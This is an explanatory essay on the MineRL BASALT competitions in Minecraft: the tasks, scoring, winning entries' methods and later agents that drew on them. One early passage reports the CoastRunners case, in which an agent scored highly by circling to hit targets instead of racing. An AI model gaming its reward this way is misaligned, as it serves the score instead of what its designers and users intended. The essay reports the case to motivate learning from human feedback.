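# The influence and legacy of the MineRL BASALT competition on learning from human feedback

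## What the BASALT competitions asked for and what they were meant to achieve

MineRL BASALT was a machine-learning competition in the video game Minecraft. Researchers from UC Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon University, OpenAI and several other institutions ran it in 2021 and 2022 as part of NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, and MineRL is software that lets programs play Minecraft. Teams built agents (programs that act in the game on their own) for four tasks, one of which was to make a waterfall and take a picture of it. Minecraft has no built-in score for these tasks, so human judges watched videos of the agents and decided which had done better.

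The organisers wanted to speed up research on learning from human feedback (LfHF). LfHF means training an AI system on information from people about what they want, instead of on a scoring rule a programmer wrote in advance.

How far the competitions succeeded is open to dispute. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023), the paper with which the organisers released their data, credits the competition with having "served to catalyze advances" in the field, but acknowledges that no agent had matched human players after two rounds. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen et al., October 2026) reports success rates for a range of methods. Its own agent, which learns from video and from its own practice, found a cave in 82% of attempts, against 95% for people. Neither it nor any other learned agent ever completed an animal pen or a house, which make up half of the tasks. GoUp, the winning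 entry of 2022, built the house in 91% of attempts, but it did so with hand-written action sequences, and the competition was meant to encourage learning.

### Rewards that go wrong

Many game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, a reward function (a formula or program) scores its behaviour, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. But the reward function rarely captures everything its designer intended.

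The usual example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people would say the point of the game is to finish the race quickly, but it awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing well enough. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

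In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, the proposal for the first contest, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) trace such failures to training that treats a reward function as the definition of correct behaviour in every possible situation. They would rather treat it as evidence of what the designer wants, which may be flawed or incomplete, and add other kinds of evidence, such as a person's demonstration of the task or judgement of which of two attempts is better. Demonstrations might have helped with the boat, since nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the course, and an agent that imitated them would try to finish it too. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human evaluation might also have stopped the circling.

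The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, in which the agent learns to copy the action a person took when faced with a similar image. With comparisons, a network called a reward model first learns to predict which behaviour people prefer, then supplies the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Why Minecraft

By 2021 researchers had many such methods and usually tested them on reinforcement learning benchmarks based on Atari video games or MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents move simple bodies. They trained an agent on feedback without showing it the benchmark's reward, then measured how much of that reward it collected. Shah and colleagues objected that an agent can pass this test while learning very little about what people want, because the environment itself makes the goal obvious. In many Atari games an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies,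 so staying in the game amounts to playing well.

The proposal cited two pieces of evidence. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, with no game score and no signal that an episode had ended. These agents reached scores comparable to those of agents trained on the score, but only "in some cases", which is weaker than the proposal's summary of the result. The second example was Hopper, a one-legged body in MuJoCo. An agent that received the same reward at every step, and therefore no information about the task, could still stay upright and earn 1,000 points, about a third of what an expert earns.

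Minecraft does not direct players toward a particular goal. They build, farm, explore and fight as they please, and an agent in a village cannot tell from its surroundings whether it should build a house or pen some sheep. Rohin Shah, the lead organiser, gave further reasons in the *Alignment Newsletter*. Researchers who work with Atari or MuJoCo can tune their methods against the true reward, which is unavailable on real tasks, and this may have made LfHF methods look better than they are. Minecraft's popularity also makes it easy to hire expert players, and YouTube has a lot of footage to train on.

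The drawback of this choice was that people had to grade the agents. Any program that could grade them could also serve as a reward function, and the competitions sought tasks for which nobody could write one.

### The four tasks

Researchers often call tasks like these "fuzzy", meaning that people can describe them and judge the result, but it is hard to write a reward function for them. The time limits below are from the 2022 contest, and the last column gives the average length of the human demonstrations that Milani and colleagues released.

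| Task | What the agent must do | Time limit | Average human demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Explore from a grassy plain until it is inside a natural cave, without digging down to reach one | 3 minutes | 60 seconds |
| MakeWaterfall | Make a waterfall in the mountains, then move to a good spot and take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes | 84 seconds |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen beside a village house and bring in at least two animals of one kind | 5 minutes | 119 seconds |
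| BuildVillageHouse | Build a new house in the style of the village, then show it from all sides | 12 minutes | 391 seconds |

Minecraft has no camera, so the agent took its picture by ending the episode, and whatever was on the screen at that moment counted as the photograph. The agent ended the episode by throwing a snowball in 2021 and by pressing the escape key in 2022. The two village tasks also required the agent not to harm the village. The organisers could only illustrate harm with examples, such as damaging a house, attacking villagers or taking animals from an existing pen.

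Some tasks are more subjective than others. Whether an agent is standing in a cave is close to a yes-or-no question, but whether a waterfall is "beautiful" or a house is in the right style depends on taste. The organisers intended FindCave as the easiest task and BuildVillageHouse as the hardest. Teams could submit a separate agent for each task, but all four tasks counted towards the final score. The organisers hoped this would favour general methods over tricks that work on only one task.

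### Rules and the retraining check

Participants could use almost any method, including hand-written rules and hand-written rewards. Shah and colleagues called this a "no-holds-barred" approach and defended it by comparison with real engineering, where designers can use whatever works. The main prohibition, based on the same analogy, was that teams could not extract data from inside the Minecraft simulator, such as the distance to the nearest tree, while training or running an agent, because such data is not directly available in the physical world.

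In the 2021 Alignment Forum discussion of *BASALT*, a commenter objected to the permissive rules and suggested that a task like MakeWaterfall might be simple enough to solve with hand-written heuristics that would not carry over to harder tasks. One of the organisers admitted to being somewhat worried about this. The team had already dropped a couple of candidate tasks for this reason, and the organiser predicted that "heuristics won't suffice either", at least without so much effort that learning from demonstrations would have been quicker.

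Each team submitted its training code and trained agents. For entries contending for a prize, the organisers read the code and retrained the agents from scratch, using at most four days of compute and ten hours of live human feedback. Teams could divide these totals among the four tasks as they liked. AIcrowd, the company that hosted the contest, required that a fluent English speaker be able to give the feedback after reading at most ten pages of instructions. Teams could not include files larger than 30 megabytes, a rule meant to keep out large models trained elsewhere. If the retrained agent was much worse than the one submitted, the team risked disqualification. Retraining within these limits also kept the contest affordable, since a team could not win simply by training the largest network on the most feedback.

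### How the scoring worked

The organisers ran every agent in the same set of freshly generated Minecraft worlds and recorded the results. A judge then watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and said which had done better, or that they were equal. In 2021 the judges made thousands of these comparisons.

TrueSkill, a rating system Microsoft developed to match players in online games, converted the comparisons into numerical ratings. It estimates each agent's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises the estimate, more so against a strong opponent, and the uncertainty shrinks as results accumulate. Each agent received a separate rating for each task. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the final uncertainty was typically around 0.7 rating points (one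 standard deviation).

Ratings on different tasks can spread out very differently, so the organisers put them on a common scale before combining them. An agent with rating x on a task received the score

(x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

where μ is the mean of all the agents' ratings on that task and σ is their standard deviation. The final score was the average over the four tasks.

The textbook method is to divide by σ alone. An example with three agents, two tasks and invented ratings shows why the organisers did not let the denominator fall below 1. On the cave task, the agents really differ (μ = 25, σ = 3). On the house task, all three fail in much the same way, and their ratings are almost identical (μ = 25, σ = 0.1).

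| Agent (invented) | Cave rating | House rating | Average score, dividing by σ | Average score, dividing by max(σ, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 24.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B | 25 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 22 | 25.1 | 0 | −0.45 |

With σ alone, agent A scores +1 for caves and −1 for houses, agent C scores the reverse, and all three agents tie. A gap of 0.2 points on the house task, well within the uncertainty of the ratings, cancels a gap of six points on the cave task. With the floor, the house scores shrink to −0.1 for A and +0.1 for C, and A wins, as it should. The floor also ensures that a task on which all agents do equally badly has little influence on who wins.

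These scores measure an agent only relative to the others that took part, so a higher score in 2022 than in 2021 would not by itself show that agents had improved.

### What changed in 2022

The second contest kept the four tasks but shifted the emphasis to fine-tuning, and was renamed *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Fine-tuning from Human Feedback*. The organisers supplied VPT (Video PreTraining), a model that OpenAI had trained on online gameplay video and that could already move around a Minecraft world. Entrants no longer had to start from scratch, but they still had to direct the model's abilities towards a particular task. They also had far more demonstrations. In 2021 there were 40 to 80 per task; for 2022, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports a total of more than 600 hours.

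The controls became more like a person's in 2022. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* explained that an agent now had to open the inventory and move the mouse to craft an item, which it could do with a single ready-made command in 2021. The same announcement offered $100,000 for human-level performance on at least three of the four tasks, meaning that judges had to prefer the agent's videos to human demonstrations at least half of the time.

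Newcomers could begin with an introductory track, which was meant to teach them the software and the submission system. The agent had to obtain a diamond shovel. This task had an ordinary reward function, with points for each new item on the way to the shovel, and a submission's score was its best result in 20 attempts. The track needed no human judges and did not test learning from human feedback.

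Milani and colleagues report that participation grew from 37 teams, 358 individuals and 271 submissions in 2021 to 63 teams, 446 individuals and 504 submissions in 2022. Shah and colleagues give the same number of submissions for 2021 but "approximately 300 registered participants", and neither group explains the difference. By either count, the 2021 contest was smaller than its sister competition, MineRL Diamond, in which agents hunt for diamonds with a known reward function. MineRL Diamond drew about 450 participants and 1,190 submissions that year.

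Participation also grew more than the number of teams that scored above the organisers' baseline agents, which rose only from 10 in 2021 to 11 in 2022 by Milani and colleagues' count. They infer that most of the additional teams were less experienced, and they attribute part of the rise in submissions to the introductory track. Both counts appear too high, since the published leaderboards place seven teams above the behavioural cloning baseline in 2021 and eight in 2022.

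### What the organisers hoped to gain

In the 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues said better LfHF methods would bring three benefits. The most direct was AI that can perform tasks without a formal specification. They gave the example of summarising articles, where no formula can specify which details matter, yet researchers had already trained a strong system on human summaries and comparisons between summaries. BASALT would extend this from text to sequential decision-making, where an agent takes thousands of small actions before anyone can judge the result. As far as the organisers knew, no earlier competition had tested LfHF in that setting.

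They also expected AI to become easier to govern. A legislature cannot usefully require that AI be "fair" or "safe", because nobody knows how to define these words precisely enough to build them into a system. But it could require developers to train their systems to match what a reasonable person would understand by those words. The proposal's example was a recommender system trained to promote content that people predict would improve a user's well-being. The organisers conceded that people may reasonably disagree about such predictions, and that LfHF does nothing to settle the disagreement.

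The third benefit was progress on value alignment, the problem of building agents that learn and pursue people's objectives. Some researchers argue that a sufficiently powerful agent with a wrongly specified objective could cause an existential catastrophe, and learning the objective from people is a natural alternative to writing it down. In the discussion of *BASALT*, the organisers claimed only that better methods would help with the problem, without solving it.

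A Minecraft contest can provide direct evidence only on the first of these promises. It could affect regulation or value alignment only if people used the resulting methods elsewhere.

The organisers hoped to hold a contest every year and to make the tasks harder as the algorithms improved. Their long-term goal was agents that could join a public Minecraft server, respect its customs, and either follow any plain-language instruction or work out what the players were building and help them with it.

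## Whether BASALT advanced methods for learning from human feedback

The organisers concluded that both contests had achieved their main goals. Teams tried a wide range of methods, and the best entries clearly beat the baseline agents. But the winners in both years relied on hand-written rules, and the teams that tried to learn from comparisons between videos got no apparent benefit in their scores.

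### The organisers' case

In their retrospective on the 2021 contest, Shah and colleagues reported that several solutions "significantly improved upon the baseline", an agent trained by behavioural cloning. The three prize-winning teams used different methods, and each scored best on a different task: obsidian on caves, KAIROS on waterfalls and NotYourRL on animal pens. The organisers took this as a sign that the tasks tested different abilities.

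The table shows the main entries from both years. Scores are normalised averages over the four tasks and are not comparable between years.

| Entry | Place | How the agent worked | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS (2021) | 1st | Scripts and an image classifier, with learned navigation | 0.67 |
| obsidian (2021) | 2nd | Imitation of demonstrations with IQ-Learn | 0.61 |
| NotYourRL (2021) | 3rd | Imitation of demonstrations, after the team dropped a reward model | 0.55 |
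| Baseline (2021) | – | Behavioural cloning | −0.21 |
| GoUp (2022) | 1st | Scripts and image detectors, with learned navigation | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2022) | 2nd | Copying actions from the most similar demonstration | 0.13 |
| voggite (2022) | 3rd | Behavioural cloning with some hand-coded triggers | 0.06 |
| Baseline (2022) | – | Behavioural cloning, starting from VPT | −0.32 |
| KAIROS (2022) | 9th | Imitation combined with human comparisons | −0.36 |
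| KABasalt (2022) | 11th | Reward modelling from comparisons | −0.38 |

Obsidian's entry is the best evidence for the organisers' case. It used IQ-Learn (inverse Q-learning), which is built around a Q-function, an estimate of how much total reward an agent will collect if it takes a given action now and acts well afterwards. Ordinary Q-learning starts from a reward and works out the Q-function. IQ-Learn goes the other way and looks for a Q-function under which the actions in the demonstrations look like the best choices. That function gives the agent a policy, since it can favour actions with a high Q-value, and it also implies a reward:

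r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here s is the current situation, a is the action and s′ is the situation that follows. V(s′) is the value of acting well from s′, E is an average over what might happen next, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The reward for a step is therefore its Q-value minus the discounted average value of the situation it leads to.

Obsidian applied the same algorithm, IQ-Learn, to all four tasks with small adjustments, and used no scripts, extra labels or live feedback. It also gave the agent a memory of recent steps. On MakeWaterfall, this let the agent learn to stay near the waterfall it had placed and end the episode there, when it might otherwise have wandered off. The organisers wanted general methods like this, but BASALT only tested IQ-Learn, which came from a separate 2021 paper by Garg and colleagues.

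Below the top three, four teams beat the 2021 baseline, but by only 0.02 to 0.26 points, and no team made much progress on BuildVillageHouse. Shah and colleagues estimated that only about five teams used their own method, while the rest modified or extended the baseline code.

The organisers also recommended BASALT as a good first project in empirical alignment research, because it was more realistic than Atari or MuJoCo but did not need an industrial computing budget. They gave $500 computing grants to 26 of the 27 applicants, and some participants wrote to thank them for the encouragement to learn programming and machine learning. This suggests that the contest worked as an introduction to the field, but it does not show whether the contest improved the field's methods.

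### Hand-written rules won both years

In their proposal, Shah and colleagues expected that teams would need to use and improve LfHF techniques to perform well. The organiser who defended the open rules on the Alignment Forum had gone further, predicting that heuristics would not be enough without a very large effort.

KAIROS won in 2021 with a state machine, a program that moves the agent through fixed stages of a task. An image classifier, trained on about 82,000 images labelled by people, assigned each frame to one of twelve classes, such as caves, mountains or water. The program also estimated the agent's position from its movements, using Minecraft's walking speed of about 4.3 metres per second. A network trained on the demonstrations steered the agent to a suitable place, and scripts handled most of the rest. In the cave task, for example, a script threw the snowball as soon as the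 classifier gave a high probability that the agent was inside a cave.

KAIROS won because of one task, MakeWaterfall, where it scored 2.81 and the next best team scored 0.21. On the other three tasks it averaged −0.05, far behind obsidian (0.74) and NotYourRL (0.69). MakeWaterfall was also the Alignment Forum commenter's example of a task that heuristics might solve. In a separate round of comparisons, the judges chose KAIROS's scripted agent as the most human-like entry.

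The top three teams were close enough in 2021 that Shah and colleagues thought a second evaluation might have ranked them differently. GoUp was the clear winner in 2022, finishing 0.60 points ahead of UniTeam with the best score on every task except FindCave.

According to Milani and colleagues, GoUp noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around, finds a target and then does something there. The team fine-tuned VPT on the cave demonstrations for the walking, trained detectors and classifiers on about 26,000 images to recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops, and used scripts for the final actions. To build a house, the agent first checked whether the ground was level by trying some movements and comparing the images before and after. If necessary, it dug or placed blocks to flatten the site, or moved elsewhere. It then ran fixed sequences of actions to build the pillars,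 walls and door, and used straight lines in the image to correct the direction it was facing.

All of this was within the rules, since GoUp worked from the game image and took no hidden data from the simulator. GoUp fine-tuned the supplied models, as the NeurIPS abstract for the 2022 contest had predicted participants would, but used them mainly to move around. Its largest leads were on MakeWaterfall and BuildVillageHouse, which the organisers had chosen partly because they involve taste.

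One defence of the organiser's prediction is that neither winner used rules alone. Both learned to navigate from demonstrations and needed people to label thousands of images. The KAIROS team's own paper, *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks in Minecraft* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021), counts the image labels as human feedback, which fits the organisers' broad definition of LfHF. But a label such as "cave" identifies what the agent is looking at, and in these entries the programmers still decided what the agent should do in response.

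The other defence is that the prediction included an exception for very large efforts, and labelling 82,000 images is a large effort. But the exception was based on the assumption that learning from demonstrations would have been quicker, and the entries that relied on learning never managed to build a house. For the waterfall, Ryu and colleagues believe that their agent of October 2026 was the first to succeed through learned behaviour alone. Obsidian's description of its 2021 agent suggests an earlier success under that year's simpler controls, though the judges still placed that agent far behind KAIROS on the task.

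So the prediction was largely wrong about these four tasks. The results are still consistent with a narrower claim, that it is hard to write a *reward function* for them, because neither winner wrote one. Both specified the actions directly, which is possible when a task has a few predictable stages. Neither contest's results contradict the commenter's worry that such methods would fail on harder tasks, such as following arbitrary instructions in plain language.

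### Reward models and comparisons

BASALT seemed better placed to advance learning from comparisons than any other part of learning from human feedback, because the contest ranked agents by comparing videos. However, none of the top teams in 2021 retrained their agents with the live human feedback on offer.

NotYourRL came closest. Its plan was to train a reward model on preferences between short clips and then use that model to improve an agent that had already learned from demonstrations. The team ran short of time, so a program generated the preferences in place of people. It followed three rules:

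- a clip of a human player beats a clip of the agent;
- a clip of the agent beats a clip of random actions;
- a clip from late in an episode beats an earlier one, on the assumption that most of the reward comes near the end.

The reward model predicted these preferences with more than 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on its rewards produced no visible improvement, so the team submitted the agent trained by imitation instead.

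NotYourRL suspected that the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. For instance, a network could score well by recognising a human player's smoother camera movements, without learning what makes a good animal pen. The team thought that real human judgements would probably have helped. Its result therefore suggests a problem with automatic labels, but doesn't show how well human comparisons would have worked.

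KAIROS put that to the test in 2022, when it abandoned its winning design for a new algorithm, Preference-Based IQ-Learning (PIQL). The agent plays, and a person watches pairs of videos of its attempts and says which is better. A reward model attached to VPT learns from these answers through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into probabilities of winning:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

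R_A and R_B are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two videos. If it gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1, it predicts that the person will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made more probable.

PIQL then trains a single Q-function using both an IQ-Learn term, which favours the actions in the demonstrations, and an ordinary reinforcement learning term, which favours actions that lead to high reward according to the reward model. Two further terms penalise the agent for straying from the demonstrations and for changing its policy too much between updates. The demonstrations are meant to teach the agent roughly what to do, and the comparisons to correct its own attempts.

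PIQL was a sensible design, but its agent scored −0.36, slightly below the baseline's −0.32. It did slightly better on caves and houses and worse on the other two tasks, which suggests that PIQL made no measurable difference. The limits on retraining, including the use of a single graphics processor, may partly explain the result.

KABasalt also aimed to train a reward model on preferences, after an initial phase of imitation learning. Much of its work went into making VPT compatible with two existing libraries, one for imitation learning and one for reinforcement learning. That could save later researchers some trouble, but the agent also finished below the baseline.

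### Open rules and research prizes

Besides the comparison with real engineering, the organisers had another reason for allowing methods they did not particularly want to encourage. They could test the common claim in AI safety that reward functions are hard to specify. If the claim is true, it should be possible to find tasks where people fail to specify a reward function even when they are free to try.

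One practical benefit was that participants had barely any questions about the rules in 2021, according to Shah and colleagues, because any way of solving a task counted as progress. Milani and colleagues contrast this with the MineRL Diamond contests, where organizers restricted methods and had to keep explaining and enforcing the restrictions. Milani and colleagues accept that competitors can usually find some way to place high on a leaderboard "without meaningfully following the intent" of a competition.

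They addressed this in 2022 with a separate set of research prizes. Five advisers each read descriptions of the entries, watched videos of the agents and awarded $1,000 to one team. The advisers could look at the scores but did not have to. UniTeam and KABasalt received two awards each, and KAIROS received one. GoUp won the $7,000 first prize but received no research award.

The research prizes rewarded teams for pursuing the contest's aims, and Milani and colleagues present KAIROS as an example. But the advisers chose winners by how elegant and ambitious they found the ideas, and judges rated the agents from two winners, KABasalt and KAIROS, below the baseline. The prizes are therefore evidence that BASALT encouraged work on LfHF, but not that the work succeeded. Only UniTeam did well in both the research prizes and the judges' ratings.

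### What the entrants did next

UniTeam's agent searched the human demonstrations for actions to copy instead of learning a new policy for the contest. It used VPT to convert each moment in the demonstrations into a list of numbers, found the moment most similar to its own situation and copied what the human player had done next. It searched again when the two situations became too different or after 128 steps (about six seconds).

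Several members of the team developed the idea further in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023), which found that the method performed comparably to trained models on BASALT data. Changing the demonstrations is enough to give the agent a new task, with no retraining. This is probably the clearest case of a method that grew out of the competition and remained interesting afterwards, and it learns from demonstrations alone.

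Voggite's main contribution was noticing that certain actions mark a change of stage. For example, once the agent has poured the water, it should start climbing down to take the picture. The team coded these triggers by hand. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), a thesis that returns to the 2022 tasks, attributes the fine-tuned agent's failure to carry out long plans, on every task except finding a cave, to the short stretch of recent images that VPT can take into account. The thesis therefore divides tasks into stages, as the winning state machines did.

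*Learning Mobile Manipulation* (2022), a thesis mainly about robotics, includes the 2021 KAIROS design as an appendix. It argues that learning from human feedback needs large amounts of data that people have collected or labelled, and that a designer can reduce this need by breaking a task into subtasks. The organiser who wrote on the Alignment Forum had expected few papers about solving BASALT with special-case heuristics, reasoning that such a paper would be embarrassing. But the KAIROS team presented the mixture of rules and learning as a contribution in its own right.

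These follow-ups all concern Minecraft, including the appendix to the robotics thesis. There is little sign that researchers elsewhere adopted an entrant's method because of its results in BASALT. Milani and colleagues' claim that the competition catalysed advances in LfHF holds much better for a modest body of work on imitation in Minecraft than for reward modelling or learning from comparisons.

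### Alignment or capability

Some critics doubt that researchers would have learned much about alignment from better results. In a later online discussion, a commenter proposed using Minecraft for a different experiment. Researchers would train an agent in the game only on objectives with a clear outcome, such as killing the dragon or filling a chest with gold. They would then test whether the system's alignment training, which included no Minecraft examples, affected how it behaved in the game, for instance whether other players still enjoyed sharing a server with it.

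The commenter cared about whether an AI system would apply human values in unfamiliar situations. On this view, an agent trained on people's opinions of waterfalls can't demonstrate that by making attractive waterfalls, because it is only repeating what it learned in the same setting. The commenter regarded BASALT as mostly an attempt to make agents competent at Minecraft.

A researcher who had worked on BASALT replied that if this counted as capability work, it was hard to see what would count as alignment. The commenter wanted to check whether a system was aligned, whereas BASALT aimed to build one that does what people want. The researcher also raised the practical objection that somebody has to tell the agent what to do, and thought AI systems were not yet good enough to understand such instructions in Minecraft without some training there.

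Both views have some merit because they address different questions. BASALT could not show whether alignment generalises, because entrants had demonstrations of the same four tasks that the judges tested them on. But methods for conveying what people want count as alignment work under the 2021 proposal's definition of value alignment.

The results give the commenter's description some support, however. Milani and colleagues observed that the 2022 agents differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. Most failed before human preferences could make much difference. If an agent cannot build a fence, for example, a judge can tell very little about whether it had learned what kind of pen the person wanted.

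## What later Minecraft agents took from BASALT

Mirror, an agent that Ryu and colleagues presented in October 2026, has made the fullest use of BASALT so far. It learned from the competition's demonstrations and attempted all four tasks. Three well-known Minecraft projects from 2022 and 2023 took much less from BASALT. Only one cites the competition, and none trained on its recordings.

### VPT's influence on BASALT

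OpenAI designed VPT, the model that entrants received in 2022, to learn from online video. These videos don't show which keys the player pressed, so an agent has no actions to copy. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with an inverse dynamics model, a network that predicts the player's key presses and mouse movements from a stretch of video.

OpenAI paid contractors to play Minecraft while software recorded their actions, and trained the inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings. Inferring a player's action is easier than choosing what to do next because the model can use video from both before and after the action. If a block of a tree trunk disappears, for example, the player was probably chopping. The model identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly in recordings held back for testing. The researchers used it to label about 70,000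 hours of online video, then trained VPT on the labelled video by ordinary behavioural cloning.

Baker and colleagues neither mention nor cite BASALT. They measured progress mostly by counting the items an agent collected or crafted. Their best-known result was an agent that, after reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward, made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. Like BASALT's organizers, they were concerned with tasks for which a reward function is hard to write. They suggest that text instructions could help with such tasks, and give building a house as an example. Brandon Houghton co-wrote both their paper and the 2021 BASALT proposal, so ideas may have passed between the projects, but there is no written record of this.

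VPT clearly influenced BASALT. OpenAI supplied the model and demonstrations for the 2022 contest, and all the leading teams that year built their agents on VPT. The contest's more human-like controls also matched VPT's.

### MineDojo and automatic judging

*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites the BASALT proposal three times, always as a comparison. MineDojo is a large collection of Minecraft tasks, software and online data, released in the same month as VPT. A program can check success on about half of its tasks, such as collecting a particular material. The other 1,560 are "creative" tasks with no simple test, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside. These are close to what BASALT's organisers meant by fuzzy tasks. Fan and colleagues describe this set as three orders of magnitude larger than BASALT's four tasks, although the actual ratio is 390 to 1.

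BASALT gave entrants recordings of people doing the same tasks that judges would test their agents on. MineDojo rejected hiring expert players for so many tasks as infeasible, and instead collected more than 730,000 YouTube videos with transcripts, about 33 years of footage.

They took a similar view of human judges, whose scoring they called "precise but more expensive". Instead they used MineCLIP, a network trained on the videos and transcripts to measure how well a 16-frame clip matches a written description. Its score was the reward for agents learning creative tasks, and an attempt counted as a success if the score passed a threshold.

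To check these verdicts, human judges assembled 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each of four creative tasks: finding a Nether portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying a carpet. MineCLIP's verdicts matched theirs almost perfectly, with F1 scores (which penalise both missed successes and false alarms) of 97 to 100 out of 100. But a person can more or less tell from a glance at the screen whether an agent has done any of these tasks, which isn't true of making a "beautiful" waterfall. Using the same network to both reward and evaluate agents also brings back the CoastRunners problem, where an agent scores highly without doing what was intended.

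MineDojo was clearly written by people who knew BASALT well, and it thanks Anssi Kanervisto, one of the competition's organisers, for feedback. It mainly took from BASALT the problem of how to judge open-ended tasks without paying people to watch every video.

### STEVE-1 and text instructions

VPT behaves like a typical player, and users cannot tell it what to do. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) combined VPT with MineCLIP to make an agent that follows short instructions such as "get dirt". The extra training cost only $60 in computing.

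Their method uses the fact that any recording shows how a player got to where they ended up. The researchers picked a moment up to ten seconds ahead in a recording and treated it as the player's goal. MineCLIP converted the frames at that moment into a list of numbers, and VPT learned to produce the actions that led there. A second, much smaller network learned to turn a written instruction into the same kind of list, mostly from 2,000 clips that people had labelled and further examples that software matched to them.

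Even then, the agent often ignored its instructions and did what players usually do. To correct this, Lifshitz and colleagues had the network score the possible actions twice at each step, once with the goal and once without it, and combined the results:

final score = (1 + λ) × score with goal − λ × score without goal

A larger λ favours actions that the goal makes more likely than usual. Suppose digging scores 2 with the goal and 1 without it, while walking scores 3 either way. With λ = 0 the agent prefers to walk, but with λ = 5 digging scores 7 and walking still scores 3, so the agent digs. In the experiments, the agent collected 15 times as much wood with this adjustment.

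STEVE-1 completed 12 of 13 simple tasks but could not build a house, which is unsurprising given that its training goals were never more than ten seconds away. People take a minute on average to complete even FindCave, the shortest BASALT task.

STEVE-1 (Lifshitz et al.) does not cite BASALT itself. It cites an early paper on UniTeam's search method in a list of eight examples of Minecraft research, but does not use the method. Its training data came from OpenAI's contractor recordings and from games that VPT played by itself. Like VPT and MineDojo, STEVE-1 relies on the MineRL software, but MineRL is older than BASALT, so its use is not evidence of the competition's influence.

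### The demonstrations

BEDD, the dataset the organisers released in 2023, contains 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks. The videos total 361 hours and provide 26 million image-action pairs, each combining a screen image with the keys and mouse movements at that moment. The organisers' account of the 2022 contest gives a total of more than 600 hours, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The 361-hour figure is consistent with the number of pairs, because 361 hours at 20 frames a second is about 26 million frames.

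BEDD is small by the standards of later Minecraft research. OpenAI's contractors recorded about 420 hours of house-building alone for VPT. Dreamer V4, a 2025 agent that learns inside its own simulation of the game, used about 2,500 hours of OpenAI's recordings. BEDD is more useful for teaching a specific task to an agent that has already learned the basics of the game from a larger dataset, which is how Mirror used it.

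### How Mirror works

Mirror uses separate models for planning and control. A video planner with 14 billion parameters takes the agent's most recent view of the game and generates the next 1.6 seconds of video, showing what a person might do. A much smaller video-to-action model then selects keys and mouse movements to make the game follow the generated video. This second model is an inverse dynamics model, like the one used in VPT, but it can be trained without any recordings of human actions.

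For BASALT, Ryu and colleagues first trained the planner on 2,946 hours of OpenAI's contractor videos. They then fine-tuned it for each task on the matching BASALT demonstrations, using the images but not the recorded actions. The video-to-action model had to learn on its own what the keys and mouse do.

Suppose the planner generates a video in which the view turns left towards a cave, but the untrained video-to-action model makes the agent jump. Although this departs from the plan, it produces a correct example of what jumping looks like. The model trains on the jump and the frames that actually followed it, and the planner makes a new plan from wherever the agent ended up. As the model improves, the agent can follow the plans further and gather examples from later stages of the task.

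The agent also needs some randomness. If it has never emptied a bucket, the planner may keep generating videos of water pouring out while the video-to-action model keeps choosing the wrong button. Random variation eventually produces the right action, and the model can then learn it. Five hours of play, or 360,000 actions, was enough to produce the BASALT results.

Ryu and colleagues also tested a version whose video-to-action model learned from the actions in OpenAI's recordings. Neither version used comparisons between videos, so Mirror extends BASALT's record on learning from demonstrations but not on learning from people's preferences.

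### Results on the four tasks

The table gives the success rate of every method in the October 2026 paper.

| Agent | Method | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, without action labels | Video planner and its own practice | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, with action labels | Video planner and recorded human actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| VIPER | Reward from a video model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
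| UniTeam (2022) | Copying from similar demonstrations | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS (2022) | Imitation and human comparisons | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Behavioural cloning | Fine-tuned VPT | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| STEVE-1 | Instruction following | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GROOT | Instruction following | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JARVIS-VLA | Instruction following | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHA | Instruction following | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
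| GoUp (2022) | Mostly scripts | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| People | – | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

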